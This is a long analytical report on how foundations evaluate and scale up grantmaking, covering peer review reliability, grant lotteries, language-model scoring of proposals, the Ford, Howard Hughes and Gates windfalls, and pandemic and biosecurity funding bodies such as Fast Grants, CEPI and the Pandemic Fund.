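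Azoulay and Greenblatt accept that some penalty for risk may be sensible, and the first measure counts flops as well as breakthroughs. But they give two reasons to think the penalty is too large. It was larger in novel areas, where exploration should be most valuable, and after renewal, risky grants produced papers that patents cited more often than papers from safe grants. The second result would make sense if risky projects had to meet a higher standard, but it could also mean that risky work simply leads to more patents.

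A funder can become less cautious without adding evaluators by changing how it combines scores. *Choose Your Moments*, by Carson and colleagues, points out that novel ideas seldom get high marks from everyone, so a funder that ranks proposals by average score will tend to reject them. It could instead let any single evaluator who strongly favors a proposal approve it. This would lead to more failed grants, which the board would have to accept.

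### Partial lotteries

If evaluators can't rank good proposals, a funder can use a partial lottery. The evaluators reject every proposal below a quality threshold and, in the version Graves and colleagues suggested, also choose a few certain winners. The funder then draws at random from the rest until the money runs out. Suppose 100 people apply for 20 grants. If the evaluators reject 60 and choose five outright, the other 35 each have a 43% chance of getting one of the remaining 15 grants. The evaluators still have to read all 100 proposals, but they don't have to argue about the order of the middle 35.

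The British Academy, which funds humanities and social science in the UK, began a three-year trial in 2022 with grants of up to £10,000. Experts checked whether each application met a threshold, and the academy picked winners at random from those that did. Swain, a vice-president of the academy, called these grants a fitting place to start because they fund innovative ideas and pilot studies. The academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) reported early signs that winners were more diverse in ethnicity and institution.

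After four rounds of the British Academy's grant lottery, many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). Rejected applicants also seemed to accept the result more readily. In autumn 2024, the Academy extended the lottery to seed funding for early-career researchers.

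These are comparisons over time, so something other than the lottery could have changed who applied. They also don't measure whether the research was better or worse. One aim was to reduce assessors' workload, but a lottery that attracts more applicants gives them more to read.

A foundation with unspent money may not need the draw. If it can afford every proposal above the threshold, it can fund them all and skip the ranking, which evaluators do worst. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best ones. Part of that gap arose because the range of fundable scores was narrow, so two reviewers could easily land on opposite sides of the cutoff. Still, it is easier for evaluators to keep out bad proposals than to find the best twenty.

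### Language models as reviewers

Language models could make an extra review almost free. Sandström and Thelwall tested several on Swedish medical fellowship proposals from 1994. The best result was a rank correlation of 0.33 with the experts' scores, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. This was 56% of the correlation between human reviewers. The model that achieved it used only titles and summaries, and did worse with the full text.

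Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test on 2,267 recent proposals to two British research councils. They used six small or medium-sized models that could run on a secure computer without internet access. The best was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which scored each proposal ten times under differently worded instructions. Its scores were too high and too close together, so the researchers compared rankings:

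| Human group | Model's average correlation with one person | Average correlation between two people |
|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewers | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Panel members | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The model was therefore not far behind one more outside reviewer, but well behind a panel member. The second comparison is a bit unfair, because panel members had read the outside reviewers' scores and comments. A funder that used the model to choose between two proposals would agree with the humans' preference 57% to 61% of the time.

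Much stronger models now exist, so these results probably understate what a funder could get today. But the results measure only agreement with people, not whether the chosen projects succeeded. A model that perfectly matched human scores would also penalize novelty wherever people did.

Thelwall and colleagues suggest using models to replace one early reviewer or to flag the weakest proposals. The la Caixa foundation already uses them to flag the weakest biomedical research proposals, and a person quickly checks the results in case the software is wrong. This saves a lot of time when a funder has thousands of applications, but wouldn't help much if it struggles to find thirty.

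Grantmakers in new fields spend much of their time on work that these tests didn't cover. The British proposals lacked their sections on the applicants and their teams, so the study couldn't test how well a model judges people. Much of what a grantmaker learns about a first-time founder during due diligence isn't written down. The tests also began with finished proposals, which leaves out active grantmaking. A model might help find neglected questions and the people who could work on them, but scoring proposals well is poor evidence that it can. Applicants might also learn to write for the software once they knew a funder was using it.

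### Why a small new field may differ

Evaluators in a new field might agree more than NIH's do. Pier and colleagues gave their reviewers only projects that NIH eventually funded. The proposals that reach a new foundation probably vary far more in quality, and large differences are easier to see.

But agreement among reviewers may also mean less in an emerging field. If the field's dozen experts trained together and share the same theory, they can all be wrong in the same way, and averaging their scores won't correct the error. Reviewers also have less evidence to judge by. In the NIH experiment by Forscher and colleagues, reviewers agreed most about the investigator, probably because papers and past grants are easy to count. People entering a new field may have neither, and Azoulay and Greenblatt found that the penalty for risk was larger for novice investigators.

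In a very small field, nearly every qualified evaluator works on subjects close to every proposal. If they are as harsh as the experts closest to the subject were in the medical school experiment, all the scores will drop. This wouldn't matter to a funder that supports the top fifth of proposals, because the order would stay the same. But a foundation with a fixed funding bar would make fewer grants and might conclude that the field had run out of good projects. Hiding the applicants' names would also be hard, since everyone would recognise the work.

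Unlike the reviewers in these experiments, foundation staff can ask questions, change a project or offer a small grant first. A six-month grant may reveal more about a new team than a fourth reader would. It also requires money, which these foundations have, more than evaluators' time, which they may lack. This approach would work badly, however, if the foundation treated every failed experiment as a reason to stop.

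## Ford, Howard Hughes and Gates after sudden gains in wealth

A foundation that suddenly becomes much richer can hire more evaluators, or it can give in a way that requires fewer judgements. The Ford Foundation gave money by formula, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) employed scientists instead of reviewing their projects, and the Gates Foundation mostly hired more staff.

| | Ford | Howard Hughes | Gates |
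|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the gain | Bequests of Ford shares, 1948 | Sale of Hughes Aircraft, 1985 | Warren Buffett's pledge, 2006 |
| Assets afterwards | $2.5–3 billion (1955) | About $5 billion | About $60 billion, counting the pledge |
| Yearly giving before | About $1 million | $56 million (1983) | $1.4 billion (2005) |
| Giving afterwards | $500 million announced at once | $200 million a year | $8.5 billion a year (2025) |
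| Time taken | Seven years | About two years, after a decade of growth | Still growing after 20 years |

### Ford's formula

Until 1948, the Ford Foundation gave about $1 million a year to colleges in Michigan, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Ford Foundation*. Henry and Edsel Ford then left it almost $500 million, mostly in Ford Motor Company shares. By late 1955, Time put the foundation's worth at $2.5 billion. The Harvard Crimson's *There's a Gift in Your Future* (1955) implies a figure closer to $3 billion.

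That December the foundation announced $500 million in grants to more than 4,000 institutions. According to the book *Ford Foundation*, this was $150 million more than it had given in its whole history until then.

| Recipients | Number | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private colleges | 615 | $210 million | $341,000 |
| Private hospitals | 3,500 | $200 million | $57,000 |
| Private medical schools | 42 | $90 million | $2.1 million |

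An evaluator at the invented foundation described earlier, who makes 20 grants a year, would need 208 years to make as many grants as the Ford Foundation did. Ford sent cheques to all the colleges within 18 months. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, every accredited private college qualified, and the size of its payroll in 1954–55 determined the amount. Colleges that had led in raising teachers' pay got a bonus.

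Ford's staff still had to decide that private colleges deserved help and that payroll was a fair measure of how much each should get, but they made those decisions once for all 615 colleges. The drawback is that a payroll formula gives the most to the colleges with the largest payrolls, whether or not they have the best use for the money.

The foundation had been planning a more selective scheme, which Time describes as $50 million for chosen colleges that would have had to raise more money from other donors. That scheme probably became the bonuses, which would explain why some accounts put the whole programme at $550 million or $560 million.

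The colleges received the money much faster than they were allowed to spend it. For the first ten years they could use only the income, and only for teachers' salaries. At an illustrative return of 4%, $210 million would produce $8.4 million a year, or less than $14,000 per college. Ford had moved most of the money from its own endowment into other institutions' endowments. After ten years the colleges could spend both the principal and the income on anything, as recipients of MacKenzie Scott's recent gifts can from the start.

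Fear of controversy may have mattered as much as a shortage of staff. The encyclopedia entry *The Ford Foundation* describes the gift as a response to attacks by Senator Joseph McCarthy and says the foundation chose "noncontroversial" recipients. The timing is not a perfect fit, since the Senate had censured McCarthy a year earlier, but large foundations still had other critics in Congress. A foundation worried about its reputation can evidently give away a great deal if it chooses recipients few people object to, such as hospitals.

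Ford soon went back to selecting individual grantees. Time's *$46 Million from Ford* reports a later set of grants to just five universities. Stanford had to raise three dollars for every dollar it received, and the others had to raise two. Selective grants annoyed some recipients. The Rockefeller Archive Center quotes Philip Mechem, a law professor who complained in 1958 about Ford's attempt to remake legal education: "whoever pays the piper is going to call the tune."

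The formula would be hard to copy in a new research field, which has no list of accredited organisations and few payrolls to measure. A funder could instead offer a fixed sum to every doctoral student who chose a thesis in the field. Some students would relabel work they were going to do anyway, so someone would have to check for this.

### The Howard Hughes windfall

Howard Hughes set up his medical institute in 1953 and gave it all of Hughes Aircraft, his defence company. The institute was meant to run laboratories, and Philanthropy Roundtable quotes a phrase from its founding that describes it as "not a general program of giving money away." For decades it spent very little. According to CAFE's *An Imposition on the Kindhearted American People*, Congressman Wright Patman argued in the early 1960s that the institute didn't deserve its tax exemption because its real business was managing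 an aircraft company.

Hughes died in 1976, and a court in Delaware took until 1984 to settle who could choose new trustees. The institute's budget grew in the meantime. The figures up to 1983 come from a history titled *Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, and the later ones from The Scientist's *Donald Fredrickson*, an interview with the institute's president:

| Year | Spending |
|---|---|
| 1975 | $4 million |
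| 1978 | $15 million |
| 1981 | $18 million |
| 1982 | $39.5 million |
| 1983 | $56 million |
| Soon after the 1985 sale | $200 million |
| 1990 (forecast) | $300 million |

General Motors bought Hughes Aircraft from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) in June 1985 for about $5.2 billion. The sale made HHMI richer than the Ford Foundation, which then had $3.5 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM to Purchase Hughes Aircraft* (1985). By then HHMI's spending had grown fourteenfold in eight years and a board of scientists reviewed its researchers' progress, so it was better prepared for sudden wealth than a new foundation with two employees.

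Only $2.7 billion of the price was cash. The rest was a special class of General Motors stock, and by late 1988 the institute was asking for more income and liquidity. In February 1989, General Motors agreed to buy back nearly $1 billion of the stock (Los Angeles Times, *GM to Repurchase Institute's Stock*, 1989).

HHMI also had to agree with the tax authorities on how much it must spend. Fredrickson told The Scientist that HHMI was not a private foundation and didn't want to become one, but needed the rules clarified. They settled in 1987, and HHMI kept its status as a medical research organisation. Such an organisation can normally show that it qualifies by spending 3.5% of its endowment a year on research, while private foundations must pay out 5%. 3.5% of $5.2 billion is $182 million, close to what HHMI was spending soon after the sale. As with most foundations today, the legal standard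 may explain HHMI's spending better than the number of good scientists it could find.

### Choosing scientists instead of projects

HHMI puts scientists on its own payroll while they continue to run laboratories at their universities. It reviews their work as a whole every few years, and the scientists can switch projects without asking. This greatly reduces the amount of evaluation required. A funder that employs 100 scientists for seven years at $1 million a year each commits $700 million in 100 decisions, while committing the same sum through $500,000 grants would take 1,400.

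*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) provides the best evidence on how such scientists perform. It tracks the papers of 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 until 2006, and compares them with those of NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships that Slate lists. NIH reviewed its grantees more often than HHMI did, expected results they had specified in advance, and was less forgiving of failure when they applied for renewal.

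The researchers gave more weight to prize winners whose records resembled those of HHMI's appointees. They then compared how each group's output changed after the appointments. If both groups had been publishing four papers a year, and HHMI's scientists then published six a year while the others published five, the method would attribute one extra paper a year to HHMI.

| Outcome for HHMI scientists | Difference from the comparison group |
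|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers among the most cited 1% | 96% more |
| Papers cited less than the scientist's worst earlier one | 35% more |

HHMI's scientists also moved into new topics more often. Azoulay and colleagues took the extra flops as a sign that the scientists were making riskier bets, not just that HHMI had picked people about to become stars. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the scientists published 39% more papers overall and 35% more flops, so flops made up about the same share of their work as before. The share of papers that became major hits rose by about two-fifths.

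The main doubt about the study concerns how HHMI selected its scientists. Its reviewers read each candidate's work and talked to people who knew them, so they may have noticed promise that doesn't appear in a list of publications. The weighting can correct only for recorded differences. A lottery among the finalists would have solved this problem, but HHMI didn't hold one. Its scientists also received more money and prestige along with their freedom, and the study can't separate the effects of the three.

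The results do fit Azoulay and Greenblatt's later finding that NIH renews risky grants less often, and the NIH experiment in which reviewers agreed more about investigators than about anything else in a proposal. A funder that chooses people relies on the judgment its evaluators make most consistently. But HHMI chose among scientists who had already won major prizes. In a field where the best candidates are 26 years old and have published two papers, choosing people may be no easier than choosing projects.

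### Buffett's gift to the Gates Foundation

In June 2006 Warren Buffett, who ran the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, pledged shares worth about $31 billion to the Gates Foundation in yearly instalments. The first was worth about $1.5 billion, slightly more than all the grants the foundation had made in 2005, according to The New York Sun's *Buffett Bets on Gates*. Bill or Melinda Gates had to stay active in running the foundation. Buffett also set a minimum for its spending, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Warren Buffett Has Given $50.7 Billion Toward Historic Multibillion-Dollar Pledges* describes:

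> minimum spending = value of last year's gift + 5% of net assets

With a gift of $1.5 billion and about $30 billion already in the endowment, the Gates Foundation's minimum annual spending came to $3 billion, more than twice what it had been giving. It could count any excess towards later years and make up a shortfall the following year. The New York Sun's *Buffett’s $31B Gift Doubles Size Of Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation* reports that the foundation also had two years to prepare.

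Experts cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Global Health and Gates Foundation* warned that the Gates Foundation would find it hard to spend the larger sums wisely. Melinda Gates said the foundation would "deepen and accelerate" its existing work, mainly in education and global health, rather than branch out. This made the problem easier because the staff already knew those fields and many of the recipients. The foundation also expected to double its staff of about 275 within three to five years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gates Foundation Adding Staff to Handle Influx of Money* (2006).

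The later figures below come from a copy of the foundation's 2022 fact sheet, the current Gates Foundation's *Foundation Fact Sheet*, and its budget announcement for 2026:

| | Employees | Yearly spending | Spending per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | About 275 | $1.4 billion | $5.1 million |
| 2022 | 1,818 | $7.0 billion | $3.9 million |
| 2025 | 2,215 | $8.47 billion | $3.8 million |
| 2030, if it makes the full cuts | 1,875 | $9 billion | $4.8 million |

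The Gates Foundation's staff grew eightfold while its spending grew sixfold. The first row covers grants alone and the others include running costs, so grants per employee fell by more than the table shows. After inflation, the foundation now spends less than half as much per employee as in 2005. This should worry any foundation that expects to become more efficient as it grows, though some of the new staff do work other than choosing grants. The Gates Foundation has offices in a dozen cities, and it says its staff usually find organisations and invite them to apply. This active grantmaking takes more time per dollar.

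At the 2025 rate, giving away $40 billion a year would take about 10,500 people. Rob Reich's guess at the size of Gates's staff implied slightly fewer.

The Gates Foundation is now deliberately limiting its staff. In January 2026 it capped its operating costs at $1.25 billion a year, about 14% of its $9 billion budget (Gates Foundation, 2026). Those costs had been on course to reach 18% by the end of the decade. The foundation will cut up to 500 of its 2,375 planned positions by 2030. If it cuts all 500, each remaining employee will have to handle about a quarter more money than in 2025. The foundation could manage this by making larger grants to organisations it already knows, but that would leave less room for unfamiliar applicants.

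A closing date helps explain why the Gates Foundation keeps spending so much. *Gates Foundation to separate assets* (2006) reports that the foundation planned to spend everything within 50 years after both Bill and Melinda Gates had died. It now plans to close on December 31, 2045, after spending another $200 billion. Fortune's *Gates Foundation doubles down on foreign aid as U.S. government largely withdraws* (2026) reports that the foundation will hold its budget at $9 billion for five years, whatever happens in the markets, and expects to raise it after that.

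Warren Buffett gave the Gates Foundation $4.6 billion in 2025. This July he gave it nothing, ending the partnership, after pausing the gift to await a review of the foundation's ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After donating $48 billion to the Gates Foundation, Warren Buffett is quietly*). The foundation can carry on because Bill Gates has promised it most of his own fortune. A smaller foundation that lost a gift equal to half its budget would have to stop funding many of its recipients.

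The Buffett family's foundations may be the next to face a sudden gain. Berkshire Hathaway announced that Buffett's remaining shares, worth about $140 billion, will go to four of them by the end of 2034. That averages $17.5 billion a year, almost twice the Gates Foundation's budget. This year the four received just under $6 billion.

### The foundations missing from the record

Ford, HHMI and Gates are famous partly because they managed to spend so much. A foundation that received a fortune, hired the wrong people and went back to funding local arts would leave little record beyond a few tax returns. If twenty foundations had tried to expand and only these three had succeeded, the surviving histories would look much the same. These three cases show that a large foundation can grow quickly, but they don't establish how often such attempts succeed.

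All three also faced outside pressure. Ford had critics in Congress, HHMI had a dispute with the tax authorities, and Gates had to follow Buffett's spending rule. Rich foundations may seldom speed up their spending unless someone makes them, which would support the view that slow spending is usually a choice. But three cases are too few to tell, and each foundation might have expanded anyway.

Someone could test this by using tax returns to list every foundation whose assets tripled within two years and track its spending for the next ten. The list would include successes, failures, and slow starters such as the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative Foundation.

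All three funders supported established work, so none had to build a field from almost nothing. The colleges Ford funded already had payrolls, and HHMI's scientists already had laboratories. Gates put $749 million into polio and $474 million into immunisation in 2025, according to the Gates Foundation's *Annual Report 2025*, and both efforts were decades old.

### New biomedical institutes

Some recent donors have returned to something like Howard Hughes's original plan by funding whole research institutes. Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg committed $600 million over ten years to the first Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, which opened in San Francisco in 2016, and later added others in Chicago and New York. The Arc Institute started in Palo Alto in 2021 with about $650 million. It gives its main scientists eight years of funding to use as they like.

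A grantmaker who handles 30 grants of $500,000 a year would need 43 years to give away $650 million. Arc's donors had to judge only a few founders and a plan. The founders then had to choose the scientists, so people who knew the field better and would have to live with the results did much of the evaluation.

An institute still needs time to spend the money. At Arc's current rate of spending, a foundation that wanted to give $8 billion a year this way would need 53 such institutes, all competing with one another and with universities for the same senior scientists. Closing a disappointing institute is also harder than declining to renew a grant, because the institute has a building, a director and several hundred employees.

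## Pandemic research and preparedness funding

The Arc Institute's long, open-ended grants draw partly on Fast Grants, an emergency programme for COVID-19 research that the Arc donor Patrick Collison helped start in 2020. Pandemics allow an unusual comparison because many of the same scientists study the same kinds of virus during and between emergencies. If grants move much faster during an emergency, a shortage of trained scientists can't be the only thing slowing them at other times.

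### Fast Grants

Patrick Collison, who runs Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen came up with Fast Grants in a five-minute phone call in March 2020 because they worried that NIH was moving too slowly, according to *How a 5-minute phone call between a millennial billionaire and an economist* (Stiffman, 2023). NIH normally takes 200 to 600 days to decide on an application. Collison and Cowen opened Fast Grants with Patrick Hsu, a bioengineer at Berkeley, about ten days after having the idea. They raised more than $50 million from donors such as Jack Dorsey, Elon Musk, and Eric and Wendy Schmidt.

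The three founders of Fast Grants describe the programme in a16z's *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants*. They wanted a form that scientists could fill in within 30 minutes, and they accepted applications only from people who ran their own laboratories or research programmes and were already working on COVID-19. They expected a few hundred applications at most, but received about 4,000 within a week and more than 6,000 in all. The twenty reviewers were mostly early in their careers and from leading universities and laboratories. At least three of them reviewed each winning application, but they didn't have to agree, because the founders were looking for projects that one or two reviewers felt strongly about. The first grants went out within 48 hours and later ones within two weeks.

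Fast Grants funded more than 260 projects, about 4% of applications, with grants averaging roughly $190,000. Grants ranged from $10,000 to $500,000, and the work had to be able to help with the pandemic within six months, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*. Recipients had to publish their results as preprints and send the funder a paragraph each month.

The twenty reviewers each spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours on the programme, or 400 to 800 hours in total. That is one and a half to three hours per grant, compared with 60 at the hypothetical foundation described earlier. It is only four to eight minutes per application, so the reviewers must have rejected most of them after a very quick look. The founders doubt that more reviewing time would have changed many decisions. The NIH experiments suggest otherwise, since a different three reviewers would probably have chosen a rather different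 list, though this matters less if many rejected projects were about as good as the winners.

Applicants saved even more time than reviewers did. The 6,000 applications took half an hour each, or 3,000 hours in total, which is less than 12 hours of scientists' time per grant. In the Australian competition that Graves and colleagues studied, scientists spent about 96 working days per grant.

Governments ran similar funding calls. *How COVID-19 has changed medical research funding* describes a British call whose funders aimed to decide within ten days, and *Rapid qualitative health research from the Global South* describes one in Chile that stayed open for 23 days.

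| Emergency call in 2020 | Applications | Awards | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants | over 6,000 | over 260 | about 4% |
| British government, rolling call | about 650 | 52 | 8% |
| Chile's research agency | over 1,000 | 63 | about 6% |

All three rejected more than 90% of their applications, so biomedical research funders clearly had no shortage of applicants in the spring of 2020.

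### How much difference Fast Grants made

The founders later surveyed the scientists they had funded. Of those who replied, 64% said their work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant sped it up by a few months. Asked about their normal funding, 57% said they spent more than a quarter of their time on applications, and 78% said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing money freely.

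The 64% figure is probably too high. The founders surveyed only grant recipients, and 81 people, fewer than a third of them, answered one of the questions about funding. Scientists who are grateful to a donor, or who hope for another grant, have a reason to overstate how much the grant mattered. Nobody reported what happened to the thousands of projects that Fast Grants turned down. If most of those went ahead anyway, many of the funded ones would have too. The founders acknowledge that most recipients might eventually have raised the money elsewhere. They estimate that some quite important work happened perhaps six months earlier than it otherwise would have.

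A better test would compare the projects that narrowly won funding with those that narrowly missed it. The founders' software recorded reviewers' scores, so someone could in principle still make this comparison. Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, told Stiffman that many efforts to improve science are made with good intentions "but without good evidence" of whether they worked.

Fast Grants also benefited from funding established laboratories. A large share of the money went to the top twenty institutions, including Berkeley, Stanford and MIT, although an applicant's institution wasn't a formal criterion for reviewers. These recipients already had equipment and trained staff, so they could start as soon as the money arrived. By mid-2021 they had produced about 356 papers acknowledging Fast Grants, but some of that output came from capacity other funders had paid for over decades.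 InfluenceWatch, an advocacy site, summarises press criticism from 2020 that young reviewers had favoured scientists with prestigious affiliations and that hasty review might produce badly designed studies.

However, many of these well-known scientists had little or no other funding when they applied. A team at Yale that developed a saliva test for COVID-19 couldn't get money in time from its own school of public health, despite Yale's endowment of over $30 billion. The laboratories' existing strength explains why they used the money so quickly, but it doesn't mean they could have managed without the grants.

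### Raising money after COVID-19

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) funds the development of vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics. Governments and foundations pledge money towards a five-year plan, CEPI commits it to particular vaccines and technologies, and the developers spend it over the years that development takes. CEPI has supported more than 50 vaccine candidates. Its main goal is to enable the world to produce a vaccine within 100 days of a new outbreak.

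In March 2022 CEPI asked for $3.5 billion. At its summit, 13 countries and two philanthropic donors pledged $1.54 billion (44%), according to *Steps Taken, a Leap Required*. The official death toll from COVID-19 reached six million the same day, so the shortfall probably wasn't because donors had forgotten the pandemic. Devex's *CEPI hopeful despite underwhelming replenishment* reports that several countries pledged money for less than the full five years. The Gates Foundation and Wellcome, a British medical research foundation, together gave $300 million, about a fifth of the total pledged. Most of CEPI's money therefore comes from governments, and the shortfall is mainly evidence about government funding.

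CEPI is now raising money for its 2027 to 2031 plan. It says it needs $3.6 billion and had secured $1.1 billion of that when it launched the plan. Some of the $1.1 billion was left over from earlier funding for existing vaccine programmes (Devex's *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks*). CEPI can hold a good deal of cash and still be short of money for new work, because developing a vaccine can take longer than one of its five-year plans. The European Union and Singapore have since backed the new plan, but CEPI said in its announcement that it was still seeking an additional $2.5 billion.

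Other health funders have also struggled to raise money. Gavi, which helps poorer countries obtain vaccines, held a pledging summit in 2025 and fell about $2.5 billion short of its $11.9 billion target. The Center for Global Development's *Mind the Gap* reports that the United States reaffirmed its decision to stop funding Gavi and that Britain and Norway reduced their contributions. Much of Gavi's work is unrelated to pandemics, so donors seem to be retreating from global health in general as well as losing interest in COVID-19. *2025 Implementation report Visual summary* (2026), from IPPS, the secretariat that tracks the 100-day goal, lists reduced funding for developing treatments for new diseases as one of the barriers in 2025.

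### From pledge to payment at the Pandemic Fund

The Pandemic Fund started in late 2022 to help low- and middle-income countries pay for disease surveillance, laboratories and trained health workers. It describes its purpose as breaking "the cycle of panic and neglect" (The Pandemic Fund, 2026).

A donor's money reaches a country in several steps. The donor pledges a sum, signs an agreement with the World Bank, which holds the money, and often pays over several years. Countries or regional bodies then propose projects with an approved organisation, such as the World Health Organization, that will carry them out. The fund's board chooses among the proposals, and the World Bank transfers money to the approved organisation, which still has to spend it.

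The accounts of the Pandemic Fund (2024) and the World Bank's *Pandemic Fund Trust Fund Financial Report* (2025) give the totals since the fund began:

| | By June 2024 | By June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Donors had pledged | $1,938 million | $2,672 million |
| Donors had paid | $1,284 million | $1,732 million |
| The board had approved | $365 million | $925 million |
| The World Bank had transferred | $111 million | $286 million |
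| Cash still free for new projects | $1,010 million | $975 million |

By June 2025, the Pandemic Fund had received 65% of the money donors had pledged. Its board had approved funding equal to 35% of pledges, and the World Bank had transferred 11% of pledges. A year earlier, the fund had earned more from investing its idle cash ($91 million) than it had transferred for projects ($86 million).

The fund also turns down most of the money countries request. In its first round, applicants requested $2.56 billion and the board approved $338 million, according to the Pandemic Fund's *Inaugural Progress Report 2023–2024*. Over three rounds, it has awarded $1.4 billion, and applicants have requested more than six times the money available (*2nd Progress Report Executive Summary*, 2026). If the money available was close to the amount awarded, they requested at least $8 billion. The nearly $3 billion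 that donors had pledged by June 2026 would cover little more than a third of that. Some requests were probably repeats from earlier rounds, and some may have been weak, but there would have to be a great many of both to account for the shortfall.

The Pandemic Fund has too little money for its task and is slow to use what it has. Its board could have approved nearly $1 billion more by June 2025 without waiting for any donor. It may have kept the money back for later rounds, which would be sensible given how unreliable its donors are. The United States accounted for all $417 million in pledges that had not yet become signed agreements. In February 2026 the board awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects, equal to about half of the cash available the previous June (Pandemic Fund, 2026).

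The gap between approvals and transfers is easier to defend, because a three-year project doesn't need all its money on the first day and paying early would only move idle cash from one account to another. But some projects also started late. Devex's *Where does the Pandemic Fund stand in its second year* reports that Ethiopia's project, which had won the first round's largest grant of $50 million, was only about to begin in the fund's second year. Some African health leaders were also disappointed by how long the fund took to approve Africa's own disease control agency to carry out projects.

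The Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the Rockefeller Foundation had paid about $36 million into the fund by June 2025, roughly 2% of the total, while the United States had paid $700 million. The fund's slow spending is therefore poor evidence about foundations, but it does suggest that delays between pledge and payment can occur even when private donors supply little of the money.

The fund says its portfolio is worth $11.5 billion, but $10.1 billion of that is money that recipient countries and international partners have promised alongside its own grants. Some of them would presumably have spent part of that money anyway.

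### The cost of stopping and starting

Suppose a country's laboratories need technicians who take a year to train. In an emergency, a donor pays for 20 of them for two years, then loses interest, and they all leave. Five years after the first grant, there is another outbreak, and the donor pays for 20 new people for two years. Over ten years the donor has paid for 80 years of work, but the technicians spent 40 of those years in training. The same money could have employed eight people continuously. If they all stayed, they would have spent eight years in training and 72 working, and they would already have been at work when the second outbreak began.

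A small permanent staff loses some of its advantage when people leave, and twenty people may be worth more than eight in the middle of an outbreak. A funder might therefore keep a small permanent staff and add to it when needed. That is difficult if donors pledge for only two or three years at a time, as some did to CEPI, because a laboratory can't promise anyone a job for longer than that. The postdocs who joined biomedicine during the NIH doubling had a similar problem when the budget stopped growing.

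The Pandemic Fund has helped train workers including 3,298 laboratory technicians and 2,402 field epidemiologists. Someone has to keep paying them after the fund's grants end. Partly for this reason, the fund asks countries to put in their own money. They have committed $4 billion so far, though poor countries in debt may struggle to keep that promise.

Private funding can end just as suddenly. The FTX Future Fund made biosecurity grants in 2022 and shut down before the end of that year.

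### Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants

Coefficient Giving is the main private funder in this report that has expanded its work on pandemics since COVID-19. It concentrates on threats that could be far worse, such as engineered viruses and *mirror bacteria*, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. According to Coefficient Giving, its biosecurity grants have grown quickly:

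| Year | Biosecurity grants |
|---|---|
| 2024 | ███ $30 million |
| 2025 | ██████▌ $65 million |
| 2026, to September | ███████████████ over $150 million |

It committed about four times as much in nine months of 2026 as the three foundations had paid into the Pandemic Fund since 2022. Its giving more than doubled in each of the two years, so its 2024 giving cannot have been at a fixed limit set by its staff or the field. Faster approvals and larger grants probably helped. It is unknown whether the newer grants do as much good per dollar as the earlier ones.

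Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on what its AI and biosecurity team can do, and its open call this year is consistent with that. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) invited anyone to send up to 500 words by May 11. The team aimed to reply to everyone by the end of June, then spend one or two months investigating the projects it liked. An applicant who wrote in on the last day could expect to wait until August, perhaps longer. The team now accepts proposals only by email, warns of a high bar and says it won't answer all of them, which a funder with spare evaluators would have little reason to do.

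But the field also lacks people to run projects. Coefficient Giving writes that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them. Its call invited proposals for a programme to match co-founders, which would be unnecessary if enough teams already existed, and for a fellowship to bring computational biologists into the field. It separately offers grants to individuals who want to change careers.

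Some potential founders don't seek grants. Coefficient Giving wrote in its notice about the call that people with exciting proposals are "often too slow to ask for funding." Grantmakers who wait for applications would miss them, and finding them takes time from the same specialists who judge applications. Hiring another biosecurity grantmaker could therefore bring in more projects and speed up their evaluation, unless that person would otherwise have founded one of the organisations the field lacks.

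### Details too dangerous to publish

An *information hazard* is true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. If a biosecurity funder knows of a way around the checks that companies make before selling synthetic DNA, it can't advertise for someone to fix that weakness without revealing it to everyone else. Fast Grants largely avoided this problem because it could ask for any research on a virus that everyone already knew about, and could require recipients to publish their work.

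The funder can still publish a vaguer request, as Coefficient Giving did. Its call asked for work on patching weaknesses in DNA screening, and for teams to test whether a well-resourced group could get around AI companies' safeguards. It did not describe any specific weakness. A vague request is safer, but outsiders have more trouble guessing what would be useful, so the funder will receive more proposals that don't fit its needs.

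Secrecy also makes evaluation harder. Every outside reviewer is another person who sees a dangerous proposal, so a funder may consult only two or three people it trusts, who may share the same blind spots. If the finished work also has to stay private, other donors can't judge its quality, and newcomers can't learn from it or use it to build a reputation. This favors people the grantmaker has already met.

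It isn't clear how much funding information hazards hold back. Many of the projects on Coefficient Giving's list carry little risk, including cheap devices to test masks, filters made from household textiles, and stockpiles of protective equipment for essential workers. A foundation without specialists or security clearances could openly fund much of this work. Information hazards explain slow grantmaking on the misuse of biology better than they explain slow grantmaking on clean air.

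### What changes in an emergency

Individual donors became much less afraid of looking foolish in 2020. Several gave Fast Grants a million dollars or more without speaking to its founders. Organisations were more hesitant, and the founders suspected that the project seemed "a bit weird" to them. Some still contributed, including Arnold Ventures and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, according to Marginal Revolution's *In Praise of Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison* (2021). An emergency therefore seems to weaken concern for reputation more when one person can decide alone than when several people must agree.

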